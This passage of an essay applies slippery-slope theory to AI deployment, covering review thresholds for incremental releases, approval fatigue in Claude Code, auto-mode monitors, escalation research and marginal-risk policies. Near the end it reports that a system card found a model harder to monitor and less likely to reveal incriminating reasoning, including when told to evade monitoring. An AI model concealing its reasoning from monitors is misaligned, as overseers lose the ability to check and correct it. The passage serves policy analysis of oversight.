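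Safeguards also lower the cost of B. A safety team that insists on good monitoring for the pilot is building part of the general release, but the monitoring also reduces the harm B does. In the earlier figures, going from A to B added 10 to the company's result, but the safety lead counted 35 of harm to outsiders. If monitoring cut that harm to below 10, the safety lead would prefer B to stopping at A, and there would no longer be a slope. If monitoring only halved the harm, the safety lead would still prefer to stop at A, but the monitoring would have made B easier to launch.

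People who want A without B could try to keep B expensive. In *Slippery Slope June*, a serialised version of his article, Volokh mentions that a city could deliberately buy cameras incompatible with face recognition. A company could likewise build employee approval so deeply into its agent that removing it would mean rebuilding the product. But a company that can afford to build this barrier can probably afford to remove it, and skimping on monitoring to keep B expensive would make A more dangerous.

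### When a better model isn't worth having

Cheaper and more capable AI doesn't always lead to wider use. Choi models a firm that buys AI and decides how widely to deploy it (*α*) and how much to spend on security (*d*). The firm's profit is:

(*θ* + *μ*)*α* − *α*²/2 − [*α*/(*α* + *d*)] × *λαθ* − *d*

Here *θ* is the AI's capability, *μ* is how ready the organisation is to use it, and *λ* is the damage from a security breach. The first two terms are the benefit of using AI minus the growing difficulty of coordinating it. The third is the chance of a breach multiplied by the damage, and the last is the security budget.

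The damage rises with *θ* because, in the firms Choi has in mind, more capable systems get more access to data and more power to act. Choi doesn't assume this happens in every firm. A firm avoids the problem if it can give a capable system only the access each task requires.

When *λθ* is above 1, security spending pays for itself, and the best level of deployment is *θ* + *μ* + 1 − 2√(*λθ*). A better model raises both the benefit and the security burden. If *λ* is above 1, the burden grows faster at first, so the firm deploys less as the model improves, until *θ* reaches *λ*. After that, it deploys more. The firm's profit at the best level of deployment is *α*²/2, which allows Choi to compare an older model (*θ* = 0.5) with a newer one (*θ* = 2), setting *μ* at 2:

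| Industry | Breach damage (*λ*) | Profit with older model | Profit with newer model | Upgrade? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retail | 0.71 | 2.30 | 3.42 | Yes |
| Industrial | 1.14 | 1.86 | 1.96 | Yes |
| Financial services | 1.25 | 1.76 | 1.69 | No |
| Healthcare | 2.00 | 1.13 | 0.50 | No |

The bank and the hospital refuse the newer model even though they fully understand it and it costs nothing extra to buy. Their refusal is rational because their controls can't contain what the model could reach. But if the bank improved its controls enough to lower *λ* from 1.25 to 1.14, it would accept the upgrade. Choi therefore describes such controls as enabling investments. In slippery-slope terms, the safeguards that make A tolerable can also make it rational to accept B, even if refusing B was rational before.

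The industries are only illustrations, since Choi sets *λ* by scaling IBM's figures for the average cost of a data breach. The firm in the model also counts only its own losses. If a breach at the bank cost outsiders as much as it cost the bank, a regulator who could limit deployment but not set the security budget would cut deployment from 1.84 to 0.26.

The model covers firms' decisions to use AI, which differ from a developer's decision to release it. A customer like the hospital can slow a step towards autonomy by declining to switch it on, but the developer can still launch the product for the retailers. The developer also has a commercial reason to supply the controls that would persuade the hospital. Choi notes that competition might push firms into upgrades they would otherwise refuse.

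### Throwing good money after bad

The best-known evidence for escalation is an experiment in Staw's *Knee-deep in the big muddy* (1976). Business students played an executive at a struggling company that could give an extra $10 million for research and development to one of two divisions. Some students chose the division themselves, while others were told that someone else had chosen it. Half the students then read that the chosen division had done badly over the next five years while the other recovered, and half read the reverse. Finally, they divided another $20 million between the two divisions as they liked.

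*Escalation Bias* (Armstrong, Coviello and Safranek, 1993) reports that students who had made the first choice themselves put 64.8% of the new money (about $13 million) into their division after bad results, but only 46.0% (about $9.2 million) after good ones. The difference was smaller among students who had inherited the choice. Armstrong and colleagues point out that the students had too little information to work out which division would earn more from the money. The result therefore doesn't show that those who stuck with the failing division were wrong.

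Attempts to repeat the result have had mixed success. Armstrong and colleagues describe one earlier study in which 96 people who had chosen a failing project gave it only 46% of the new money. They then ran their own versions with 365 students, making seven comparisons across decisions about advertising and product design. In five, students reinvested more after good news than after bad, and in the other two the difference was small enough to be chance. For product design with annual results, for example, they reinvested 45.8% after bad news and 48.5% after good.

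Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers (2021), in the *Economics and Business Review*, translated Staw's text into Polish and gave it to 365 participants, who allocated more money to the division that was doing well, regardless of who had chosen it. Other results are more favourable to Staw. Martens and Orzen (2021), in *Escalating commitment to a failing course of action*, found that people responded differently to bad news when it meant a financial loss and they had made the original investment. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025), a preregistered study, reports partial support.

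The bias therefore seems to depend heavily on circumstances. *Cleaning Up the Big Muddy* (Sleesman, Conlon and colleagues, 2012) pooled more than 35 years of research to compare the many proposed causes. Some of these causes aren't mistakes from the manager's point of view. A manager whose career depends on avoiding visible failures may keep a project going until it succeeds, even though the company would do better to close it.

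These experiments differ greatly from decisions by a company's board. Armstrong and colleagues' students typically needed about 15 minutes, decided alone and risked no money of their own. Directors have months to decide, and colleagues and staff to check the figures, which should weaken the bias, but they also have reputations to protect, which could strengthen it. *An Empirical Test of Staw and Ross Prescriptions*, by Dunegan, Barton and Duchon, tested some of the usual advice in a working organisation and found conditional support for giving the later decision to someone who did not make the first one. Anthropic doesn't separate the decisions this way, since its chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer sign off on one deployment after another. Its directors are more detached, but they usually hear about a deployment decision only afterwards.

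The research is also hard to apply to AI because Staw's students received only one kind of bad news, about earnings. An AI agent can sell well and still leak data or ignore instructions. Managers who expand its use are responding to good commercial news, so they may show no escalation, even if the safety team thinks they are reckless. The bias would be easier to suspect if an agent both lost money and misbehaved, and the company released it more widely to rescue it.

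### Bills that only new revenue can pay

A developer that reserves computing capacity for years ahead owes the same amount whether or not it releases its next model, but the commitment may still favour a release. Using capacity that is already reserved may cost little extra, which makes a release cheaper. And a company that can't pay its bills may fail or lose its independence, so money this year can be worth more to it than a larger sum later.

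Suppose a company owes 100 for computing this year and its existing products bring in 80. A limited release would add 15, while a wide release would add 30 this year but cost 20 later in lawsuits and lost customers, for a net gain of 10. The limited release is better by 5, but it leaves the company 5 short of its bill. If investors will lend it the missing 5 for a charge of less than 5, the company should still choose the limited release. If they won't, it can pay the bill only by choosing the wide release.

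Investors' patience matters a great deal, and investors who were promised rapid growth may be less patient when growth slows. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 about models that could speed up AI research. Ten mentioned financial pressure as a reason for companies to release such models publicly. One of the 25, a startup founder, said that AI labs "need to raise another $20 billion every year" and do it by managing investors' expectations and showing revenue growth. The $20 billion was a round number mentioned in conversation, not a figure from a company's accounts.

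In the same interviews, people also gave reasons to keep models internal. Twelve mentioned the advantage over competitors, and ten mentioned limited computing capacity, since a company can't use the same chips to serve customers and to run its own research. Of the 20 who gave a clear answer, half expected companies to keep these models internal and a fifth expected a public release. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, so those who agreed to talk may not be typical. Still, their answers suggest that large computing bills push companies towards the most profitable use of their capacity. For an ordinary model that is probably an access step, but for the most capable models it may be an autonomy step taken only inside the company.

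In September 2026, Karpf (2026) wrote in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic, after two profitable quarters in a row, was preparing to sell shares by advertising a potential market of $30 trillion. Shareholders who buy because of that figure will presumably expect fast growth from the company, although the figure is not a revenue target and no customer is obliged to spend any of it. Karpf, a critic of the company, believes that Dario Amodei's worries about AI are sincere but come second to his commercial ambitions, because Amodei called for slower development without delaying the sale.

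The sale could also reduce the pressure to release. Anthropic can use money from new shareholders to pay its computing bills without releasing anything, and its shares rose in November when it announced a delay. Whether the sale increases the pressure overall depends on how much of the new money Anthropic has already committed to spend.

### A launch with a date

In Volokh's account, political momentum works by winning over legislators. A company has no legislators to persuade, but it usually has a roadmap, a plan of what it will release and when.

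Once a company has announced a release date, the safety team has to make the case for a delay, whereas before the product team had to make the case for releasing the model. Regular launches can have the same effect without any announcement, because customers and journalists notice when a new version is late. Customers also plan around the releases they expect. A customer that has trained its staff and dropped another supplier because it expects an unsupervised agent will be annoyed if the developer stops at the supervised one, especially if a salesperson promised otherwise.

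In one small example, the schedule for Claude 3.7 Sonnet evidently influenced the testers' offer to finish in 72 hours, but Amodei gave them longer. A chief executive can stop this kind of momentum with one instruction, which no single legislator can do.

A roadmap also gives opponents a warning they rarely get in politics. Volokh mentions Pete Shields, founder of the group that became Handgun Control, who openly described registration as a preliminary step to prohibition. Most campaigners are less frank, so voters have to guess what will follow. An employee who can read the roadmap knows that B is planned and can object before the company has spent anything on A. Members of the public can do so only if the company publishes its plans. Sometimes, though, the company settled on B from the start, and the roadmap only records that decision. In that case, A may have done little to make B more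 likely.

### Is a pilot an option to stop?

Small first steps look more favourable when treated as what finance calls real options, investments that give a company the right, but not the duty, to invest more later. Suppose B costs 60 and has an even chance of earning 100 or 20. It earns 60 on average, so a company that goes straight to B gains nothing on average. Now suppose A is a pilot that costs 10 and reveals which amount B would earn. If B would earn 100, the company goes ahead and makes 40, less the cost of the pilot. If B would earn 20, the company stops and loses only the 10 it spent on the pilot, instead of the 40 it would have lost on B. With the pilot, the company gains 10 on average.

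But all of the improvement comes from stopping after bad news. If the company goes ahead anyway, it loses 40 on B half the time, and its average result falls to a loss of 10. With these figures, the pilot is worth running only if the company would stop more than half the time when the news is bad.

Adner and Levinthal (2004) argue in *What Is Not a Real Option* that companies often don't stop developing a product after bad results. They compare a new product with a financial option, such as the right to buy a share at a fixed price. The option's holder can see the share's market price but can't raise it, and the right expires on a set date. But a product team can change the product, look for other customers and ask for more time, so a bad result shows only that this version failed with these customers by this date. Adner and Levinthal call this the "impossibility of proving failure".

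Executives and project managers also see the decision to end a project differently. An executive with a dozen projects may lose little by dropping one, but that project's manager may lose a career. Adner and Levinthal heard staff at one technology firm use the name "death row" for projects that the firm had formally decided to end but kept reprieving.

A safety problem in a pilot leaves just as much room for another try. If an agent ignores its instructions, the team can retrain it, add a filter or give it fewer tasks. Each of these may be sensible, but they all keep the project going. Anthropic and OpenAI don't specify in detail which test results would cross a danger threshold, so an employee who thinks it is time to stop has very little to cite in support.

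The timing of bad news also matters. Suppose the company in the example gets the news after spending 45 of the 60 that B costs. Finishing now costs 15 and earns 20, so it should finish, even though it would not have started if it had known. *Real Options and Resource Reallocation Processes* (Adner, 2007) calls this kind of persistence "rational escalation", and it can happen without bias or impatient investors. If a safety test takes place days before a launch, when the company has paid for nearly everything, only a very serious finding would therefore make stopping worthwhile, whereas a less serious one might have been enough a year earlier.

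Adner and Levinthal's remedy is to decide in advance which customers and technical approaches the team may try, which milestones it must reach, and when the project ends if it hasn't reached them. Such a deadline works in the opposite way to a launch date on a roadmap, because the project stops if nobody acts. Other scholars answered that the problems Adner and Levinthal had raised were problems of implementation. In their reply, *Real options and real tradeoffs* (2004), Adner and Levinthal objected that these critics had ignored what a company gives up by stopping projects efficiently. A company that closes projects on schedule will lose some of the unexpected opportunities that experiments turn up, and an AI company would sometimes abandon an agent that another month's work could have made safe.

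Their account also suggests that companies that really use their options should abandon projects earlier and more often than other companies do. For an AI developer, the relevant figures would be the share of its pilots that ended without a wider release and how many of those ended because of a safety finding. If every pilot leads to a general release, the developer may be very good at choosing pilots, but it can't cite them as evidence that it is willing to stop.

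## Do small steps escape review inside a company?

Milestones and deadlines can stop a project only if its steps are large enough for someone to set them. Many steps in AI deployment are too small for that. A company releases a slightly better model, or lets an agent do one more kind of task without asking permission, and nobody thinks the change needs a meeting.

Volokh calls the legislative version of this problem small-change tolerance. *Small Change Tolerance Slippery Slopes (Reposted)*, an instalment of his article on his blog, The Volokh Conspiracy, uses a ban on .50-calibre rifles as an example. Few people own such a rifle, and nobody expects the ban to have much effect on gun rights or gun crime. Voters have limited time for politics and a single vote almost never decides anything, so most won't study the proposal. They may instead follow the politicians, newspapers or campaign groups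 they usually agree with. Journalists get bored, and few want to cover the sixth or seventh step in a series.

People who do object may face social consequences. In *Small Change Tolerance Slippery Slopes and the Desire to Avoid Seeming Extremist*, Volokh adds that someone who campaigns hard against a minor ban can look like a fanatic. Legislators also must keep working with the same colleagues, so they concede small matters to gain something on larger ones. He considers this kind of slope plausible but far from certain. People who hate all tax rises, for instance, might resist ten increases of two points more fiercely than one jump from 20% to 40%.

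The first of these reasons is much weaker inside a company. An AI developer pays people to examine its models, and one tester's finding can delay a release, so testers have good reason to look closely. The social reason probably still applies. Testers who object to every minor update may seem petty to colleagues whose help they will need later, so they may save their objections for big launches.

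But testers' time is limited, and a company that frequently releases models can't examine each one from scratch. So it needs rules for when a change is big enough for a full review. Voters ignore small changes out of habit, whereas a company decides in advance which changes it will examine less closely. That makes it easier to avoid a full review by keeping changes small, but also easier to find and fix this weakness in the rules.

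### Six gains of 9%

Suppose a company measures capability with a single number, which stands at 100 when it gives a model a full review. It then makes six releases, each 9% more capable than the one before. A rule could require another full review:

- when a model is at least 10% better than the last release;
- when it is at least 10% better than the last model that had a full review; or
- when it reaches a fixed danger level, here 150.

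| Release | Capability | 10% over last release? | 10% over last full review? | At or above 150? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 109 | No (9%) | No (9%) | No |
| 2 | 119 | No (9%) | Yes (19%) | No |
| 3 | 130 | No (9%) | No (9%) | No |
| 4 | 141 | No (9%) | Yes (19%) | No |
| 5 | 154 | No (9%) | No (9%) | Yes |
| 6 | 168 | No (9%) | Yes (19%) | Yes |

If the company measures capability gains from the last release, it never does another full review, even though the sixth model is 68% more capable than the one it reviewed. If it measures them from the last full review, the second release triggers a new one, and customers never get a model that is 10% or more above the capability of the last one reviewed. A fixed danger level also eventually catches the series, but only if the company has set the level correctly.

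Small steps can escape review without anyone trying to evade the rules. OpenAI explained in its 2025 Preparedness Framework that newer training methods let it release better models more often. Frequent small releases can be safer than rare large ones, since the company learns from each before making the next.

The arithmetic also assumes that a company can measure a 9% gain, but often it can't. When a model gets nearly everything right on a test, a better model can't score much higher. In *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined how Anthropic had judged whether Claude Opus 4.6 could automate research. The model had already reached the ceiling on most of the relevant tests, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff. People who use a model every day may notice a large jump in ability, but 16 of them probably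 couldn't reliably tell a 9% gain from an 11% gain.

### Where the companies start counting

Under the May 2025 version of its policy, Anthropic used to compare each new model with the last one that had received a comprehensive assessment. It ran another assessment if "effective compute", a measure that combines computing power with better training methods, had grown at least fourfold. It also ran one if six months' worth of fine-tuning and similar improvements had built up, a condition meant to catch small gains that the first would miss.

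The July 2026 version has no such number. Anthropic promises a separate analysis when a model is "significantly more capable" than models it has already analysed in public. That earlier analysis can be in a Risk Report, a system card (the document on testing and safety that usually accompanies a new model) or another "public artifact". If each release comes with a system card that discusses the relevant risks, Anthropic is in effect counting from the last release rather than from the last full review.

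The regular Risk Reports reduce the problem because they cover every publicly released model. But their schedule only limits how long gains can build up between reports, not the size of those gains. Gains of 9% a month would compound to the full 68% between two reports six months apart.

OpenAI's 2025 framework is closer to using a fixed danger level. It applies to any new or updated deployment with a "plausible chance" of reaching a danger threshold that existing safeguards don't address, so a long series of small gains should eventually trigger a review. The framework's examples are less strict. They include every frontier model (one of the company's most advanced) that OpenAI plans to release, but incremental updates only if the gain in capability is "unexpectedly significant", so a large but expected gain might not count. The Safety Advisory Group settles unclear cases. OpenAI may have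 changed some of this since, because eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported in August that the company was preparing a new version.

For models that fall under the European Union's AI Act, OpenAI also keeps a report on each model's risks. Every six months it checks whether the reports on its most capable models need updating. It measures changes in capability since the report's last update, which is the safer baseline. It makes an exception if it plans to release a more capable model within a month. When it releases an updated model, it may run "lighter-touch" tests to decide whether more are needed. How closely OpenAI reviews next month's release therefore depends largely on whether it treats that release as a new model or as an update of the old one.

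The law mostly lets companies decide when a model has changed enough to need a new disclosure or assessment. Kwon and Casper give the example of an internal system that a company assesses in January and then adjusts every day through February. By March the system may be able to do much more, but the company won't have had to disclose anything if its own criteria class each adjustment as immaterial. California and New York require large developers to explain how they decide that a model has changed enough for a new disclosure, but neither state sets a threshold. Under the European code of practice, a company must reassess a model when it has reasonable grounds to believe that its earlier safety case no longer holds, but the company itself decides whether it has such grounds.

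### "Not a frontier model"

In 2025, two companies used labels to explain why they had released a model without the usual safety document. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 to software developers on 14 April without a system card. Its new framework is dated 15 April. A spokesperson told the news site TechCrunch that "GPT-4.1 is not a frontier model" and so wouldn't get a system card. When OpenAI added the model to ChatGPT a month later, its head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, said that GPT-4.1 brought no new ways of interacting with a model and was no more intelligent than o3, another OpenAI model.

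Whether that is a good answer depends on which model GPT-4.1 is compared with. By OpenAI's own figures, GPT-4.1 solved 54.6% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a widely used programming test, nearly two-thirds more than the 33.2% solved by the older GPT-4o. But o3, which came out two days after GPT-4.1 with a system card, solved about 69%. GPT-4.1 was therefore a large step up from its predecessor but no advance on the best model OpenAI had assessed. The comparison with o3 seems better for judging the danger that a model will help someone do something new, provided that o3 was at least as capable in every area that mattered. Customers choosing between GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 might reasonably have wanted the comparison with GPT-4o.

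Google released its model Gemini 2.5 Pro under the label "experimental" on 25 March 2025 and opened it to all users of the Gemini app within days. It did not publish a model card, its version of a system card, at the time. Google replied to criticism that experimental releases were a limited way to gather feedback before a full launch, that it had tested the model for safety, and that the model card would follow. It published a short one in mid-April. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing the company of breaking a transparency promise it had made at an international summit in Seoul. Google said it was keeping its commitments.

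Google's label is harder to defend than OpenAI's, because an experiment open to everyone who has the app is about as large an access step as a full launch. An experiment with a few hundred testers is a smaller one. In both cases, what the company published and when depended on the label. Neither case is evidence that the company skipped its internal tests.

The practice extends beyond these two companies. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes the adoption of model cards and system cards as uneven.

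OpenAI's releases in September 2026 are more ambiguous. On 3 September it published the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) for a model that had reached the highest of its danger levels for cyberattacks. On 22 September it added an appendix about two further models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. A week later it added another about "dots", always-on agents powered by Astra. An appendix is more than GPT-4.1 got at its launch, and it makes some sense to describe a product next to the model it runs on. But dots are a step up in autonomy, and an agent that runs all day can do harm that the same model can't do in a short conversation. OpenAI had no new model to assess, so under a rule based only on capability, the gain would have been zero. The 2025 framework covers this in principle, because it applies to "significant new features" that make existing reports out of date, but someone still has to decide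 that the features are significant.

### Customers who stop checking

Customers can also give a model more autonomy without any new release. By default, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, originally had to approve each command and file change. For *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic used an automated tool to analyse millions of interactions without staff reading them. It compared people who had signed up since September 2025 by how many sessions they had completed.

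Users with fewer than 50 sessions approved every action automatically in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was above 40%. Users also interrupted the agent more often as they gained experience, from 5% of turns at around ten sessions to about 9% later. (A turn is one stretch of work between the user's messages.) Anthropic concludes that experienced users still supervise the agent, but now do so by letting it work and stepping in when something goes wrong.

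That may be right, but the interruptions are weak evidence for it. Users most often interrupted to supply missing context or corrections (32%) or because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). They can interrupt for either reason without looking for dangerous actions. The people who reach 750 sessions may also have been more trusting from the start, since those who disliked the agent would have stopped using it. And the study covers one company's product, used mostly for programming.

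*SWE-chat* (2026), an independent study of real programming sessions, suggests that users supervise coding agents mostly after the agents have acted. Users interrupted the agent in only 3.5% to 5.2% of turns, depending on how much of the coding they left to it, but asked for corrections after about 46% of prompts. Correcting the agent afterward can fix bad code, but it is too late if the agent has already deleted a database.

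Anthropic's study also found growth in autonomy that no release review could have caught. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest 0.1% of turns grew smoothly from under 25 minutes to over 45, with no jumps when Anthropic released new models. Anthropic suggests that users were learning to trust the tool and giving it harder tasks, while the product improved. The longest turns became somewhat shorter after mid-January, when the number of users was growing fast.

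A user with a hundred approval requests is in much the same position as Volokh's voter. Each request takes attention, nearly all are harmless, and checking any one rarely makes a difference. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls the result "approval fatigue". So small-change tolerance is stronger among a company's customers than among its paid reviewers.

*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, August 2026) reports that users approved 97% of requests for permission. This rate doesn't show how carefully they reviewed the requests, since the commands they approved may all have been safe. Anthropic also paid 1,053 professional testers to work on a programming task and replaced one of the requests with a plainly dangerous command. Only 143 of them (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.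 The testers were not working on their own projects, and people may be more careful with code they care about. However, *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a survey of developers, found a similar link outside the laboratory. Developers who found supervision more demanding agreed more strongly that they approved code they didn't fully understand.

Many users no longer approved each command individually. By June 2026, nearly half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a standing rule that let some commands run without a permission request, and that share was rising by about one percentage point a week. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

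Anthropic responded with a larger step toward autonomy. From 14 August, new sessions on most of its subscription plans ran in "auto mode", in which a second automated system checks each action and blocks those it classifies as risky. In late October, Anthropic began extending auto mode to most of its Claude apps. The customers' small steps had made the company's step easier to justify, because giving up a human check that catches 13.6% of dangerous commands loses little protection. In the same test, auto mode blocked 89%.

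This sequence fits the definition of a slope for anyone who accepted AI agents only because a person would approve each action. It is much less clear that the sequence made anyone less safe. By Anthropic's figures, the new check caught over six times as many dangerous commands as the old one, and it would better protect people who had switched off all checks if they adopted it. Anthropic sells the product and has an interest in fewer interruptions, but it published a detailed safety case that its own policy apparently didn't require. The policy calls for extra analysis of a public model when its capabilities increase, and a new default setting doesn't increase them.

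### When the people watching get used to it

Paid reviewers may also fail, regardless of thresholds, if they judge each step by the one before. Francesca Gino and Max Bazerman tested this in *When Misconduct Goes Unnoticed* (2009). Participants approved or rejected other people's estimates of how much money was in a jar, and the estimators had a reason to aim too high. Participants who saw the estimates rise gradually over many rounds were more likely to accept inflated ones than participants who saw them jump all at once.

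It would be unwise to rest much on the 2009 paper alone. By the end of 2023, journals had retracted four of Gino's other co-written papers because of problems with their data, and in 2025 Harvard University revoked Gino's tenure. Gino denies falsifying data.

David Welsh and colleagues (2015) offer separate support in *The Slippery Slope*, though they studied the people cheating rather than the people watching. In experiments with several rounds, participants were more likely to cheat when the temptation grew in stages than when it came all at once, partly because they could reuse the excuses they had found for small offences. The effect was weaker when the researchers first encouraged participants to focus on avoiding mistakes.

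Neither set of experiments closely resembles a release review. Participants made decisions about small sums of money in a single sitting, and it was fairly clear what counted as cheating. Anthropic's test is different again, since the dangerous command was a sudden change that testers missed because they were tired of approving things. Still, the jar experiment suggests a reason to compare each model with a fixed reference as well as with the previous model, even when reviewers are conscientious.

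The best-known account of conscientious people sliding in this way is *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), by the sociologist Diane Vaughan. It examines how NASA came to launch the shuttle *Challenger* in January 1986 with a fault that its engineers knew about. Rubber seals in the booster rockets were supposed to keep hot gas away from the joints, and the design did not allow for any damage to the seals. On the second shuttle flight, in 1981, gas eroded one of them. Engineers investigated, calculated that the seal could survive worse damage, and accepted the erosion as a tolerable risk.

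More erosion followed on later flights, and each time the people involved extended what they regarded as normal. In 1985, after gas had burned through one seal, managers formally made the problem a reason not to launch, then waived that restriction for every later flight. On the night before the last launch, engineers at the company that made the boosters advised against flying in such cold weather, and their managers overruled them. All seven crew members died. Vaughan calls the process the "normalization of deviance" and argues that the people involved were mostly following the rules.

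NASA did review its small steps. Engineers examined the seals before one flight after another, and they loosened the standard through those reviews. A company that fully reviewed every release could still loosen its standard in the same way, so counting from the right starting point solves only part of the problem.

The comparison has limits. Vaughan chose a case known to have ended in disaster, and many other organisations may have accepted a small fault, been right about it, and never been studied. NASA was also a public agency with no rival selling shuttle flights. Vaughan could trace how its standard shifted because a presidential commission had put the agency's internal documents on the record, and nobody has done the same for an AI company.

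Outsiders have to rely mainly on system cards. In the GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI reports that the model would be harder for its safety systems to monitor than its predecessor, because Astra has more control over what its written reasoning reveals and is less likely to include anything incriminating. OpenAI released it anyway, explaining that most of this evidence came from tests in which it had told the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra broke safety restrictions less often overall. One such decision isn't a drift in standards, and to find a drift, a reader would have to follow the same measure through several releases. OpenAI warns that scores in earlier cards are generally not comparable with the new ones because it keeps changing its tests. NASA's engineers, by contrast, could examine the same kind of seals after nearly every flight, since ships usually recovered the boosters from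 the sea.

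## Does one release serve as a precedent for the next?

NASA's managers could cite every shuttle that had returned with damaged seals as a reason to accept similar damage on the next flight. Judges use earlier rulings in much the same way, but they have stronger reasons to follow earlier decisions than managers do.

Much of a ruling's influence on later cases comes from the reasons judges publish with it. In one of Volokh's examples, an American court allows the government to punish bigoted insults because insults "add little to rational political discourse". That reason also applies to swearing and flag burning, so a lower court may feel bound to allow bans on those too. The first court could give a narrower reason, such as that only bigoted insults have so little value. But later judges, who have a duty to treat like cases alike, may find the general point about insults persuasive and the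 limit arbitrary.

Volokh shows that a court can slide down a slippery slope even if its members never change. Suppose four of nine judges want to allow bans on all insults. Three want to protect all insults, but would rather allow bans on all of them than only on bigoted ones. The last two want to allow bans only on bigoted insults, and their second choice is to protect all insults. A proposal to allow bans on all insults gets four votes and fails. An exception for bigoted insults passes with six votes, from the first four judges and the last two. Extending the exception to all insults then passes with seven, from the first four and the three who object to singling out bigoted insults, so the two judges who wanted only the narrow exception end up with the result they like least.

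Precedents also spread because rules have vague limits. In The Volokh Conspiracy's *Judicial-Judicial Small Change Tolerance Slippery Slopes and the Extension of Precedent*, Volokh describes a judge who finds that courts have imposed liability in four fairly similar situations. The judge may quickly conclude that the rule covers every case in between, and doubt only rulings that differ greatly from the rest. If a new case goes slightly beyond the last one, colleagues rarely think the extension is worth disputing, and the judge may sincerely say the rule was always that broad.

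A company has no duty to treat like cases alike, so it can release one model and hold back a nearly identical one without explaining the difference. Companies do give some reasons. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework v2*, the company documents its safety advisers' decisions and reasoning. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) requires each Risk Report to explain whether the benefits of the company's models justify the risks, and to describe noteworthy changes in safeguards since the last report. But if an employee argues that the company let the last model through, the chief executive can ignore the argument.

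Some earlier findings do carry over to later releases. If OpenAI has found that a model falls short of its "High" danger level, a compressed or fine-tuned version ordinarily needs no extra safety measures unless there is reason to believe its capabilities have increased significantly. OpenAI also expects to reuse safeguards, so most deployments may need few new ones. Both rules save work and are usually sensible, since a compressed copy of a harmless model is probably harmless. They also resemble precedent, and what counts as a "significant" increase is vague. A reviewer who applies them to a version of a version may be relying on tests of a much older model.

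### Eight releases, one point each

A marginal-risk baseline gives earlier releases more weight, because they become part of the standard for later ones. Suppose we could measure in points how much serious harm the available AI models make possible, starting from zero, and each release may add at most one point. If every release adds a full point, the total reaches eight after eight releases, even though each stayed within the limit. A fixed ceiling of three would stop the fourth release.

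The rules at OpenAI and Anthropic are stricter than this, because neither company counts its own models in the baseline. OpenAI's advisers consider the risk from "non-OpenAI deployments", and Anthropic considers "the risks unavoidably posed by other AI systems". A company with no rivals couldn't go beyond a one-point model, because a two-point model would be two points above a baseline that was still zero. But if there are two companies, one can release a one-point model, the other a two-point model, and the first a three-point model, so that they reach eight points after eight releases.

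OpenAI puts its comparison to a particular use. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI "may adjust our requirements". Fortune (2025) reported criticism of this clause. The full framework requires OpenAI to confirm rigorously that such a release has happened, and then sets three conditions:

- The change must not "meaningfully increase" the overall risk of severe harm.
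- OpenAI must acknowledge the change publicly.
- Its safeguards must remain more protective than the other developer's, and it must share information to back this up.

The last condition prevents companies with this clause from using one another's releases to justify ever weaker safeguards. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards score 90 and a careless rival's score 50. OpenAI could drop to 51, but a third company with the same clause couldn't use OpenAI's example to go below 51. The standard falls further only if a company without such a clause keeps lowering it. The first condition is weaker, because each of the eight one-point steps might seem too small to be meaningful. The clause may change in the new version of the framework that OpenAI was preparing in August.

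Anthropic uses marginal risk to decide whether to go ahead at all. If it considers the risk from the whole industry high and justifies its decision partly by marginal risk, it must use its Risk Report to compare its models and safeguards with competitors', explain the benefits of continuing, and describe what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. Anthropic also promises to admit when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if it adds little to the risk from everyone else's models, so readers should at least be able to see the total risk rising.

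The argument for such comparisons is that withholding a model achieves little if an equal one is already available. Anyone who wants to misuse a five-point model can use the rival's, while the company that held back loses customers and perhaps influence. Anthropic's policy used to commit it to keeping the absolute risk from its models acceptable whatever other companies did. Anthropic dropped that commitment in February 2026, arguing that if careful companies paused alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". It added that this situation had not yet arisen.

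This argument is strongest for a model that is equal to one already on sale and has safeguards at least as good. It is weaker for a slightly better model, which is what each step in the climb to eight involved. Even an equal model can add to the risk if it is cheaper, or if it would still be available after the rival had withdrawn its own. A risk is "unavoidable" for a company only if the rival would have taken it anyway.

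*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) recommends something closer to the fixed ceiling, with each framework defining the maximum risk a company will accept, including a safety margin. But one company's ceiling can't stop another company's fourth release. In aviation, Ziosi and colleagues point out, a regulator sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents for everyone. They also describe an older comparison, called "globally at least equivalent", which accepts a new risk if equal or greater reductions elsewhere make up for it. Under that rule, a release that added a point would require removing a point somewhere else, so the total wouldn't rise.

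A change in one company's rules can become a precedent for other companies. In GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, AI governance researchers worry that others will use Anthropic's change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. They still think it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to leave promises in place that it won't keep.

### Ten launches without a disaster

An earlier release can reassure people in two ways. They may reason that it was probably safe because careful people approved it, or that the next one will probably be fine because nothing terrible happened after the first.

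Volokh calls the legal version of the first inference the is-ought heuristic. In The Volokh Conspiracy's *Attitude-Altering Slippery Slopes*, he imagines asking a non-expert whether peyote, a hallucinogenic cactus, is dangerous. The person knows that Congress banned it and presumably consulted experts, so they can reasonably conclude that it is probably dangerous. Volokh suggests, but doesn't claim to prove, that laws influence opinion most when people have no strong views, find the subject complex and trust the institution that decided.

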